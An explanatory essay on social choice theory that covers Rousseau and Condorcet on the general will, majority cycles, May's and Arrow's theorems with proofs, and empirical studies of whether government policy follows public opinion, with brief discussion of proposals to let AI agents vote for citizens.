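# Can Human Reason and the Popular Will Be Combined into the Inputs of a Governing System?

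## What does it mean to turn a people's will and reason into a collective decision?

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can get from what its members want or believe to a collective decision. Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet founded it in eighteenth-century France, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes procedures that turn individual votes, preferences, judgments or levels of welfare into a collective decision, preference or judgment. The group may be a committee, a court, a panel of experts or a whole electorate.

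The theory bears on an old complaint that government follows neither reason nor the wishes of the public. Some people propose a better procedure, or a machine, that would follow both. Any such proposal depends on whether the preferences and judgments of millions of people can supply one coherent input, and that question comes before the question of who or what governs.

### Will and reason

"Will" here means what people prefer. "Reason" means what they judge to be true or right, and their grounds for it. Suppose a town has money for one project, and Ana prefers a swimming pool while Ben prefers a library. Neither is mistaken, but if they disagree about whether the old bridge can carry lorries, at least one of them is wrong, and an engineer could find out which. Most political opinions mix the two. Someone who votes against the pool may dislike swimming or may believe that the town can't afford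 the upkeep, and their ballot looks the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* likewise notes that a ballot may express a voter's personal preference or a judgment about the candidates' relative strengths.

According to Young, in *Optimal Group Decisions*, what a voting procedure should aim for depends on why people disagree. If their values differ, it should aim for a fair compromise. If some of them misperceive the merits, it should aim for the answer most likely to be correct. The eighteenth-century founders of voting theory took this second view on faith. Young adds that under suitable conditions both aims lead to the same voting method. Even then, a wrong result would mean something different under each aim.

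Jean-Jacques Rousseau, the Genevan philosopher, tried to derive both the people's will and reason from a single vote. In the chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762) available from Standard Ebooks as *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, he distinguished the will of all from the general will. The will of all is the sum of private wills, each aimed at a private interest, while the general will concerns only the common interest. His method for deriving the general will from private wills was rather vague. He proposed taking away "the pluses and minuses that cancel one another", which leaves the general will as the sum of the differences. For example, a hundred farmers along a river might each want more water at their neighbours' expense, but all want the dam upstream to hold. Their competing claims on the water cancel, leaving their shared interest in the dam.

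Rousseau attached conditions to this. Citizens need adequate information, and they should make up their minds without communicating with one another, because once factions form, there are only as many votes as there are factions. If one faction outgrows all the others, the winning opinion is merely its own. He wanted no factions or, failing that, many of roughly equal size.

In a later chapter, titled *Voting* in the Standard Ebooks text, Rousseau changed the question that citizens answer. The assembly asks them whether a law conforms to the general will, not exactly whether they approve of it. A citizen who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about the general will. For Rousseau, then, a vote is a judgment about a will, so his view is hard to classify under either reason or will. He added that all of this holds only while the majority still has the qualities of the general will.

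Condorcet's position is clearer, and Barnett's *The French Connection* translates the relevant passages of his 1785 *Essai*. For Condorcet, a voter who ranks B above A asserts that "B is better than A", which is either true or false. When the vote is on a law or a candidate, the correct decision is the one that would best serve the common good. Because voters can err, Condorcet could use probability to ask which result is most likely to be right. This led to his jury theorem, which describes when many fallible votes produce a reliable decision. But he wrote that early societies adopted majority voting for the sake of peace, because authority had to lie with those who held the force.

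Scholars disagree about how close Rousseau's and Condorcet's views were. Grofman and Feld (1988), in *Rousseau's General Will*, argued that the two shared a model in which there is a common good, citizens sometimes misjudge it, and the assembly's vote is the most reliable way to find it. *Rousseau's General Will and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* rejects this comparison, arguing that for Rousseau the majority's opinion constitutes the general will, so voters have no independent fact to get right. Rousseau's proviso seems to count against the unqualified form of that reading, since a majority that simply constituted the general will could never cease to carry it. But a defender can reply that the majority constitutes the general will only under the right conditions, which is compatible with the text.

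### Inputs, a rule and an output

Social choice theory reduces any governing system to inputs, an aggregation rule and an output. In a parliament, the inputs are the members' votes, the rule is the method of counting them, and the output is whether a bill passes. In an algorithm, the inputs might be people's rankings of the options, the rule a formula, and the output the top option. The options are called alternatives, and a profile is the full list of every individual's ranking of them. An aggregation rule is a function that takes a profile, or a set of individual judgments, and returns a collective ranking, choice or judgment.

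"Function" here has its mathematical sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an aggregation rule is just a mapping, in effect a table that lists an outcome for every possible profile. Different sets of instructions can produce the same table, so anything proved about the table holds whether people or computers fill it in.

Three voters who choose between two alternatives can produce eight profiles. If each profile can lead to one of three results (a win for either side or a tie), there are 3 to the power of 8, or 6,561, possible rules. Dictatorship is one of them, since a rule that copies voter 1 and ignores the rest still gives a result for every profile.

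A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is above B and B is above C, A is also above C. Arrow treated transitivity as part of what makes a person's preferences rational. Pairwise majority compares the alternatives two at a time and puts A above B if more people rank A above B than B above A. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other in this way.

Condorcet's example, in Barnett's translation, has 60 voters. A gets 23 first places, B gets 19 and C gets 18, so A wins an ordinary election. But all of A's supporters prefer C to B, all of B's supporters prefer C to A, and 16 of C's 18 supporters prefer B to A. In pairwise votes, C beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, while B beats A by 35 to 25. C is therefore the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first places, and A loses to both rivals. Here pairwise majority gives a transitive ranking (C, then B, then A) by using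 information that the ordinary ballot does not record.

### Three voters, three alternatives

Condorcet found that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each person's ranking is transitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) opens with the smallest case, which needs three voters. Voter 1 ranks the alternatives A, B, C, voter 2 ranks them B, C, A, and voter 3 ranks them C, A, B.

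| Contest | Voter 1 (ABC) | Voter 2 (BCA) | Voter 3 (CAB) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| A against C | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

The majority ranks A above B and B above C, so a transitive ranking would put A above C, but two of the three voters prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it has no Condorcet winner. Whichever option the group chooses, two thirds of its members prefer the same alternative. The same happens in a group of three million if a third of the members hold each ranking.

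Each voter in the example has consistent preferences. Voters 1 and 3 put A over B, voters 1 and 2 put B over C, and voters 2 and 3 put C over A. These are three different majorities, so the cycle doesn't mean that one group of people holds contradictory views. *Complexities of Majority Voting* makes the general point that several distinct majorities are likely to exist at once in all but the simplest circumstances.

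With only two alternatives, majority preferences cannot form a circle, and there is also a strong argument for majority rule. Kenneth May (1952) proved in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that meets four conditions. The rule must give a definite result, which can be a tie, for every possible profile. It must be anonymous, so swapping two voters' ballots changes nothing. It must be neutral, so the result reverses if every voter reverses their vote. It must also be positively responsive, so an alternative that is ahead or tied wins outright if some voter moves towards it.

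Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives a short proof. Anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal and the rule still picks X. If every vote is reversed, Y must win by neutrality. But the numbers are unchanged, so X must also win, which is a contradiction. Equal numbers therefore mean a tie. If one undecided voter then switches to X, positive responsiveness breaks the tie in X's favour, and further votes for X keep X the winner. By neutrality, the same holds for Y.

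A voting rule that gives one member two votes breaks the anonymity condition. A rule that requires two thirds of the vote for X breaks neutrality, though that can be reasonable when one side deserves a presumption in its favour, as innocence does in a jury trial. A rule that requires unanimity and otherwise declares a tie breaks positive responsiveness.

May thought his result extended beyond two alternatives, since a group's choice among many could be built from its choices between pairs. Arrow objected, in a passage Hansen quotes, that this works only if the pairwise choices are transitive. If a group chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, those choices don't determine what it should choose from all three. Arrow added that with more than two alternatives, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including counting first-place votes, so majority rule is no longer the only candidate.

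No anonymous and neutral rule can name a single winner in the three-voter cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves this in two steps, but a single renaming gives a shorter proof. Suppose the rule picks A from the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB. Replacing A with B, B with C and C with A on every ballot turns them into BCA, CAB and ABC. By neutrality, the winner must now be B. But these are the same three ballots cast by different voters, so by anonymity the winner must still be A. An anonymous and neutral rule can therefore only declare a three-way tie, and any way of breaking the tie favours some voter or some alternative.

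### What "coherent" can mean

People who ask for a coherent collective decision may be asking for any of three things.

People may want a transitive ranking. The three-voter cycle shows that pairwise majority cannot guarantee one, and Arrow's theorem shows the same for every rule that meets a short list of conditions. But transitivity is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. A dictator's ranking is transitive, and so is a permanent tie among all the alternatives, although in the three-voter case that tie disregards three majorities of two to one.

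A group may want its judgments to be logically consistent. This goal concerns the group's reason, and the task is to accept or reject related propositions, not to rank alternatives. For example, a council contradicts itself if it affirms "the dam is unsafe" and "unsafe dams must close" but denies "this dam must close."

Or they may want a result that does not depend on arbitrary features of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on voting methods gives an example of a procedure that fails this test. Three voters rank four candidates, from best to worst, as B, D, C, A; A, B, D, C; and C, A, B, D. The chair first puts A against B, and A wins 2–1, eliminating B. Then C beats A 2–1, and D beats C 2–1. D is elected, although all three voters prefer B to D. Had the chair started with A against C, then put the winner against B and the winner of that against D, the same ballots would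 have elected B. Each round has a definite winner and each voter's preferences are consistent, yet the outcome depends on the order the chair chooses.

People can disagree about what counts as arbitrary. The order of votes on an agenda is plainly arbitrary. The choice between counting first places and counting pairs, which determined whether A or C won in Condorcet's example of 60 voters, is less clearly so, because people can give reasons for either method.

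### A voting rule is not a definition of the popular will

A voting rule determines what a group will do, while a definition of the popular will specifies what the people as a body want. The two are easy to confuse because they can have exactly the same mathematical form, taking a profile as input and producing a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between using an aggregation rule as a voting method and using it to evaluate states of society. It notes that the purpose affects what the inputs should contain, since bare rankings are easier to justify for voting than for a planner who wants to know which state of society is better.

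A voting rule can be a good way to reach a decision without defining what the group wants. A committee stuck in a cycle might sensibly draw lots, which is fair, quick and hard to rig, but nobody thinks the result shows what the committee wants. Similarly, if a constitution requires two thirds of the vote for an amendment and a change fails with 60 percent, the rule has worked as intended, but few people would conclude that the public wanted the old text. Rousseau himself varied the required majority, wanting near unanimity for grave questions and accepting a margin of one vote for urgent ones, and he presumably did not think that the general will changes with the urgency of the business.

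The founders' criticisms of existing elections also depend on the distinction. Borda complained, as Barnett reports, that people wrongly believed a plurality of first places always shows the wish of the electorate. That complaint makes sense only if the electorate's wish is distinct from the result of the count. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, found that Borda's own rule, which gives an alternative one point for every alternative ranked below it on each ballot, sometimes estimates the best alternative more sharply than majority comparisons do. This finding likewise assumes that the best alternative is distinct from the result of the count.

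How much a theorem about voting rules can prove about the popular will depends on what we take votes to be. The political scientist William Riker and his followers take Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. The theorem is about aggregation rules, so their conclusion also requires the premise that the popular will, if it existed, would have to be the output of such a rule. Someone who thinks the count constitutes the will can readily accept that premise, but someone who thinks, with Condorcet, that votes are fallible evidence of something else has no obvious reason to.

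## Do existing governments fail to reflect what their citizens think and want?

People who complain that government ignores the public usually say that policy does not follow public opinion, and assume that the public has opinions settled enough to follow. Political scientists have tested both ideas, mostly with American polls.

### Does policy follow opinion?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) provides the best-known evidence that governments fail to reflect what their citizens want. Gilens had collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change, and his team had checked whether the government made the change within four years. Excluding partly adopted proposals left 1,779. For each one, Gilens estimated support among people at the 50th percentile of income, who represented average citizens, and at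 the 90th percentile, who represented the economic elite (well-paid professionals, not billionaires). He and Page added a measure of whether organised interest groups, on balance, favoured or opposed each change.

They then used regression, which estimates how much the chance of a policy change rises with each group's support. On its own, average citizens' support predicted change well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model held the support of the elite and interest groups fixed, the coefficient fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for the elite and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and that although they often get what they want, this happens only because richer people want it too.

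The two income groups rarely want different things. Their levels of support had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey errors common to both groups. When opinions are this closely correlated, researchers can tell whose support affects policy only from the small differences between the groups. Bashir (2015) argued that this makes the estimate of 0.03 untrustworthy. He generated artificial data with a similar correlation and a true coefficient of about 0.4 for average citizens, and in more than 20 percent of trials the regression still estimated it to be close to zero.

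However, that simulation is weak evidence. Correlated predictors make estimates less precise but don't bias them. Bashir kept only about one in twenty of his artificial datasets, the ones in which each group's support, taken alone, predicted policy about as well as in the real data. This selection and the way he converted the outcome into a yes or no lowered the average estimate to 0.11. Without those two steps, near-zero estimates appear in fewer than 1 percent of trials.

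His simpler objection still holds. The majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 proposals, and middle-income Americans got their way on 47 percent of them. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien broke these cases down.

| Who wanted the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle in favour, rich against | 78 | 20 | 58 |
| Rich in favour, middle against | 107 | 40 | 67 |

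The rich won 98 times (58 blocked changes and 40 adopted ones) and the middle 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. But a near-even split doesn't show that average citizens have influence, since a government that tossed coins would also produce one. A better comparison is with a government that ignored both groups and adopted the changes only the rich wanted at the same rate as the changes only the middle wanted. The real government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or about 32 percent. If it had adopted both kinds at that rate, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87, because the middle was more often defending the status quo. The actual result was the reverse, so the rich seem to have had an advantage. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle wanted, a difference of borderline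 statistical significance. That advantage is much smaller than 0.76 against 0.03 would suggest.

The same data can support both pictures. Suppose that 60 percent of middle-income people favour every one of a hundred bills, while support among the rich is 90 percent for the bills that pass and 55 percent for those that fail. Both majorities want all hundred bills, so they win and lose equally often. In a regression, however, only the rich appear to influence the results, because only their support varies with the outcome. Branham and colleagues found that the Gilens and Page result comes largely from proposals on which the two majorities agreed but differed in size. Whether the government "ignored" the middle in such a case depends on whether it owes people the outcome that most of them want or a greater effort when more of them want it.

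The poor did worse than either group. According to Branham and colleagues, the government adopted 18.6 percent of the changes that only the poor favoured, a smaller share than the 23.8 percent it adopted when no group's majority was in favour. Even when majorities of the poor, the middle and the rich all wanted a change, the government adopted it within four years only 40 percent of the time. People arguing about oligarchy tend to overlook this apparent failure to enact what majorities at every income level want. American institutions make it much easier to block a law than to pass one, and the whole Gilens and Page model accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, so most of the variation came from something other than the opinions of income groups. Party may be one factor. Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, studied 49 Senate votes from 2001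 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected partisan bias.

The United States might be an unusual case because of its high inequality and expensive campaigns. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, therefore assembled about 3,000 policy proposals from thirty European countries over nearly forty years. They compared support among the poorest fifth, the middle three fifths and the richest fifth with what governments later did. Policy matched the views of the rich somewhat better than those of the poor, with the middle in between. The gap was fairly small, though they consider it important. They found no systematic support for four common explanations of the gap: economic inequality, weak rules on campaign finance, low union membership and low turnout.

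Other European work finds a wider gap. *Unequal Responsiveness and Government Partisanship in Northwest Europe* (2023) applied Gilens's method to Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden and found that policy in all four countries fitted the preferences of affluent citizens much better than anyone else's. The findings differ partly, again, because the studies measure different things. Persson and Sundell mainly compared policy with what each group wanted, while Gilens's method estimates how strongly policy varies with each group's support. The debate over method continues in Enns's *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), which blames a choice of method for a generation of confusion about responsiveness.

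All of these studies take one proposal at a time. Researchers who look at broad movements of opinion reach a more favourable verdict. James Stimson, Michael MacKuen and Robert Erikson (1995), in *Dynamic Representation*, combined many survey questions into a single index of how liberal or conservative the American public's mood was. They found that when the mood moved, policy moved in the same direction, partly because elections replaced politicians and partly because sitting politicians anticipated the next election. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, studied the effect in the other direction. Polls usually ask whether the government should spend more or less, so the answer reflects the gap between the level people want and the level they have:

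relative preference = preferred level − actual level

If government spending rises and the level the public prefers stays the same, fewer people should want further increases. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and on a set of social programmes, which suggests that the public has at least some idea of what the government is doing.

These findings can coexist with an advantage for the rich. If opinion in every income group moves left together, policy can follow the average while still giving the rich extra weight. A general mood also leaves most specific decisions open. A public that wants "more spending on health" hasn't said whether it wants hospitals or insurance subsidies, so lobbyists and parties can often decide that.

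### Do citizens have settled views?

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) gave the classic reason for doubt. University of Michigan interviewers had asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse reported that only about 13 in 20 people took the same side of an issue from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing.

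Converse found evidence that people had not simply changed their minds. If opinions drift steadily, answers four years apart should resemble each other less than answers two years apart. A correlation of 0.4 over two years would fall to about 0.16 (0.4 times 0.4) over four. But on the question he examined most closely, about the government's role in housing and electric power, the correlation hardly fell at all. His explanation was that a minority held firm views and nearly everyone else was answering more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes".

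In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Christopher Achen replied that the same pattern would appear if everyone had stable views but the questions measured them badly. Suppose each answer is a person's true view plus a random error. The correlation between any two interviews is then V / (V + E), where V is the variance of true views across people and E is the variance of the errors. If E is 1.5 times V, the correlation is 1 / 2.5, or 0.4, whether the interviews are two years apart or twenty, even though no one has changed their mind. After correcting for such errors, Achen found that underlying views were very stable. He also found that politically interested and educated people gave answers with nearly as much error as other people did, which suggests that vague questions were at fault. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James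 Snyder supported him by averaging answers to many questions on the same subject, which cancels some of the error. The averages were much more stable than single answers.

The statistics can't fully settle the matter, because "error" means whatever varies from one interview to the next, whether the cause is a badly worded question or a person who is of two minds. John Zaller (1992) argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* that most people are of two minds. They hold considerations for and against a policy, and they answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone might support a health bill on Monday while thinking of a sick neighbour, and oppose it on Friday while thinking of their taxes. Such a person has something like an average position, so Achen is right that there is a quantity to measure. But it is odd to call that average the person's considered will, since they may never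 have weighed the two thoughts against each other.

A government may only need opinion to be stable across the public as a whole. In *The Rational Public*, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1992) examined half a century of American polls and found no significant change in collective opinion on more than half of over a thousand repeated questions. When opinion did change, it was usually for understandable reasons, such as a war or a recession. The averages stay stable because random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in a big sample.

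This argument shows less than it may seem to, because errors cancel only if they don't lean the same way. Suppose that 30 percent of people have a firm view on a dam, and 80 percent of them favour it, while the other 70 percent of people guess. If the guesses split evenly, the poll gives 24 + 35 = 59 percent in favour every year. That result is stable and on the right side, but far below the 80 percent support among people with a view. Now suppose the question's wording makes the guessers a little wary, so that 65 percent of them say no. The poll then gives 24 + 24.5 = 48.5 percent in favour, and the dam loses every year.

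Wording does affect people's answers. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, describes an experiment in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said that the first would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When the description said that 400 would die for certain, only 22 percent did. Some political examples are less clear-cut. Americans are much more willing to spend on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare", but someone might reasonably take "welfare" to mean particular programmes that they dislike. The disease experiment can't be explained that way, because the programmes were identical under both descriptions. This is a problem for anyone who needs a profile, because an aggregation rule takes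 each person's ranking as given, and here people's rankings depended on how the experimenters described the options.

The same question arises for people who build software to follow human moral judgments. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Kyle Boerstler, Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated the same cases in a different order across ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants changed their answers roughly 10 to 18 percent of the time, and more often when they found the decision hard. Designers of such software usually question each person once, so they may build in a choice that the person would have reversed a few days later. The result also suggests that most answers are stable, since participants were consistent more than four times in five even on controversial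 cases. Designers could repeat the questions to find out which answers are firm.

### A will that politics makes

Even when citizens hold firm and stable opinions, politicians who act on them might not be carrying out an independent popular will, because they may have created those opinions themselves. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, made this argument in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He thought that people reason well about their work and households, where they bear the results of their mistakes, and much worse about national affairs, where one person's care makes no difference. Politicians and interest groups can therefore shape opinion by methods much like those of commercial advertising. The apparent will of the people is then a "manufactured will", produced by the political process rather than driving it. Schumpeter left the popular will out of his definition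 of democracy for this reason, and defined it as a system in which leaders gain the power to decide by competing for votes.

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Larry Bartels argued that most citizens choose a party through social identities such as religion, class and race, and then take many of their policy opinions from the party. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) gave strong evidence for the second claim, using repeated surveys of the same people. In the American election of 2000, for example, George W. Bush's plan to invest part of Social Security in the stock market became a prominent issue. Voters mostly changed their view of the plan to match their candidate, rather than switching candidates to match their view.

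Achen and Bartels also doubted that voters can even punish bad government. They reported that beach counties in New Jersey turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of fatal shark attacks, for which he was hardly responsible. In *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall checked attacks across many elections and found no convincing effect. This makes the most famous example doubtful, but the argument about parties and opinions doesn't depend on it.

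If Achen and Bartels are even partly right, studies of responsiveness need a more careful reading. A party that persuades its supporters to want a law and then passes it will appear responsive to opinion. Persson and Sundell measured policy years after opinion, so the policy can't have caused the opinion, but a campaign for the policy could have. They say that their data can show only correlations.

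Still, leaders can manufacture public opinion only to a degree. Wlezien's thermostat research shows that the public pushes back against changes in spending, which is hard to reconcile with a public that wants whatever its leaders want. Getting an opinion from someone else also doesn't make it any less a person's own, since most people get their views on bridges from engineers. The important test is whether they would keep the opinion after hearing the other side, which an ordinary poll can't measure.

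### Replacing elected government

Some writers conclude that elected government cannot be fixed. In a 2018 talk, *A Bold Idea to Replace Politicians*, César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies economies and collective behaviour, proposed giving each citizen a software agent that would learn their preferences and vote on every bill in their place. He argued that a few hundred representatives cannot reflect the variety of millions of people, and that citizens don't have time to vote on everything themselves.

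Arandjelovic (2021), in *AI, Democracy, and the Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, made a harsher case against democracy and drew a different conclusion. He argued that democracies quickly become oligarchies in which a few people control the opinions of many, and that politicians who depend on re-election cannot tell voters uncomfortable truths. He also argued that most citizens lack the understanding that political decisions require, and that better education won't supply it. He wanted AI to help people move to a mixed constitution, in which elected bodies would handle some matters and expert or randomly selected bodies would handle others. But he firmly rejected letting present-day AI make laws, because political decisions involve value judgments that he thought no one could fully formalise. He cited Arrow's theorem as a simple illustration of the difficulty.

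The evidence partly supports the claim that governments fail to reflect what their citizens want. The rich have some advantage in most places researchers have studied, and many changes with broad support never happen. But none of this evidence compares elected governments with a machine or a mixed constitution, so it can't show that either would do better. Hidalgo's agents would remove the politicians between citizens and the law, and perhaps the lobbyists too. But the agents would still learn from answers that vary with the wording of the question and from week to week, and someone would still have to choose a rule for combining the agents' votes.

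The usual arguments for replacing elected government also conflict with each other. One is that it ignores what people want, which is a fault only if what people want is worth following. Arandjelovic's main charge is that most people don't understand the issues, and on that view a government that ignored the polls might deserve praise. (Whether many poorly informed votes can still add up to a sound judgment is a separate question.) A critic can hold both positions by proposing that the public choose the aims and experts choose the policies. But the critic must then find out what the public's aims are, and polls on particular bills mix aims with beliefs about what will work.

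Anyone who says that government ignores the popular will assumes that this will can be identified and compared with policy. Gilens and Page, and most of their critics, measure it by asking whether survey respondents prefer a single proposal to leaving things as they are. This is a sensible working measure, but the pollster chooses which two alternatives to compare. Suppose that the public is divided over three tax plans in the same way as the three voters in the majority cycle. If plan A is in force, a poll finds that two thirds of the public prefer C. If the government then adopts C, the next poll finds that two thirds prefer B, and if it adopts B, two thirds prefer A. Whichever plan the government chose, a researcher who polled the public on the right pair would report that it had defied a large majority.

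## Can individual rankings be combined into one collective ranking?

A government stuck with the three tax plans could replace pairwise majority with another aggregation rule. Kenneth Arrow, as a graduate student, asked whether any rule would do better. Earlier writers had studied the properties of particular voting methods. Arrow instead listed the properties that an acceptable method should have and asked which methods have them. He proved that with three or more alternatives, no method has all of them.

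### Five conditions

Arrow's theorem concerns a fixed group of people and a fixed list of alternatives. Each person ranks all the alternatives, perhaps with ties, and each person's ranking is transitive. The rule receives these rankings and nothing else. It gets no information about how strongly anyone prefers one alternative to another, because Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. He wanted the rule to meet five conditions:

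- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
- Transitive output: the result is always a transitive ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties.
- Unanimity: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank A against B.
- No dictator: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else prefers.

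Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when a finite group of two or more people ranks three or more alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Arrow calling the conditions "value judgments". He didn't regard them as self-evident, so each needs a reason.

A rule should have an unrestricted domain because people choose it before they know what the voters will want. Even three people ranking three alternatives can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, since each person can rank the alternatives in 13 ways if ties count.

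Arrow first defended transitivity by arguing that a group's choices should be rational in the way a person's are. The economist James Buchanan objected that a group is not a person. Arrow then gave a better reason. If the group's ranking is transitive, the final choice doesn't depend on the path taken to reach it, so a chair can't decide the winner by setting the order of the votes.

Unanimity is open to objection, even though a rule that violated it would sometimes deny people what they all want. In *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, Mackie (2009) imagined a herding people who all come to believe that slaughtering their cattle will bring paradise on earth. Most outsiders would be glad of a rule that stopped them. The herders' preference rests on a false belief, so the example is an objection to following the group's will when its reason has failed.

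The ban on dictators rules out only a person who gets their way on every pair of alternatives even when everyone else disagrees. As Mackie points out, it still allows rule by two people, or votes weighted by wealth.

Independence requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. Suppose a town ranks a pool above a library, and some residents then change their minds about a car park. It would seem strange if this made the library overtake the pool. The Borda count, which gives two points for first place and one for second when there are three options, allows this to happen, as an example with five voters shows.

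| Three voters | Two voters | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 6 | 7 | 2 | B |
| A, B, C | B, A, C | 8 | 7 | 0 | A |

In the first profile, A gets two points from each of three voters, for a total of 6. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. B wins, although three of the five voters rank A first. In the second profile, the other two voters have moved C from second place to last, which gives A two more points and the election, even though no voter has changed how they rank A relative to B.

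### Why no rule meets all five

Most proofs of Arrow's theorem either start with a group that can impose its preference and shrink it until one person is left, or identify a single voter whose change of ranking changes the result. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni 2024) gives a short proof for rankings without ties, based on the smallest group that can impose its preference. A slightly different version also covers ties.

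Suppose a rule meets the first four conditions. A group "wins" for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever all the group's members prefer A to B and everyone else prefers B to A. By independence, only voters' preferences between A and B matter, so a single profile with that split is enough to tell whether the group wins. (Under the Borda count, by contrast, the three voters who preferred A to B won or lost depending on where the other two put C.) By unanimity, the whole population wins on every pair, and a group with no members wins on none.

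A group that wins on one pair wins on every pair. Suppose a group wins for A over B. Let its members rank A, B, C and everyone else B, C, A. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule has a result for this profile. The result puts A above B because the group wins on that pair, and B above C because everyone agrees. By transitivity, A is above C. But only the group's members prefer A to C, so by independence the group also wins for A over C. Now let the members rank C, A, B and everyone else B, C, A. The result puts C above A by unanimity and A above B as before, so C is above B, and the group wins for C over B. Repeating these two steps shows that the group wins on every pair.

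Next, take the smallest winning group and suppose that it has at least two members. Divide it into two smaller groups, the reds and the blues, and call everyone else the greens. Let the reds rank A > B > C, the blues B > C > A, and the greens C > A > B. This is Condorcet's three-voter profile with groups in place of single voters.

- The reds and blues prefer B to C and together they win, so B is above C.
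- Only the reds prefer A to C. They are too small a group to win, so C is above A or level with it.
- Only the blues prefer B to A. They are also too small to win, so A is above B or level with it.

B is therefore above C, C is at least level with A, and A is at least level with B. No transitive ranking fits this, so the smallest winning group cannot have two or more members. Under majority rule among seven people, for example, the smallest winning groups have four members. With two reds, two blues and three greens, B beats C by 4 to 3, C beats A by 5 to 2, and A beats B by 5 to 2.

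The smallest winning group must then be one person, whom we can call Dana. So far, Dana is only certain to prevail when everyone else takes the opposite view. Suppose Dana ranks A first, C second and B third, while everyone else puts C first and ranks A and B in any order. Only Dana prefers A to C, so the collective ranking puts A above C. Everyone prefers C to B, so it also puts C above B. By transitivity, it puts A above B, however the others rank those two. By independence, the position of C doesn't matter either, so A is above B whenever Dana prefers A to B. The same argument applies to every pair, which makes Dana a dictator. If there are more than three alternatives, the argument works for each set of three by having everyone rank the rest at the bottom.

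For three people, three alternatives and no ties, D'Antoni could check every candidate rule. Such a group can produce 216 profiles, and there are more than 10 to the power of 168 ways to assign a collective ranking to each. The conditions leave eight of these rules. Three are dictatorships. Majority rule and "minority rule", which follows the one person who disagrees with the other two, both fail on Condorcet's profile. The other three reverse one chosen person's preference between two alternatives unless everyone agrees. Suppose that person is voter 1, who ranks C, B, A, while voter 2 ranks B, C, A and voter 3 ranks C, A, B. The rule puts A above B and B above C, in each case against voter 1, and C above A because all three agree. This is also a cycle, so only the dictatorships remain.

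Textbooks often describe Arrow's theorem as a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, and recent work has made that description precise. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended D'Antoni's method to rankings with ties. They proved directly that any rule with an unrestricted domain, unanimity, independence and no dictator must return a cycle for some profile, just as pairwise majority does. This result is logically equivalent to Arrow's theorem, so it adds insight but does not strengthen the conclusion. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) treats the same result as a failure of unrestricted domain, because a rule that may return only transitive rankings has no output for such a profile.

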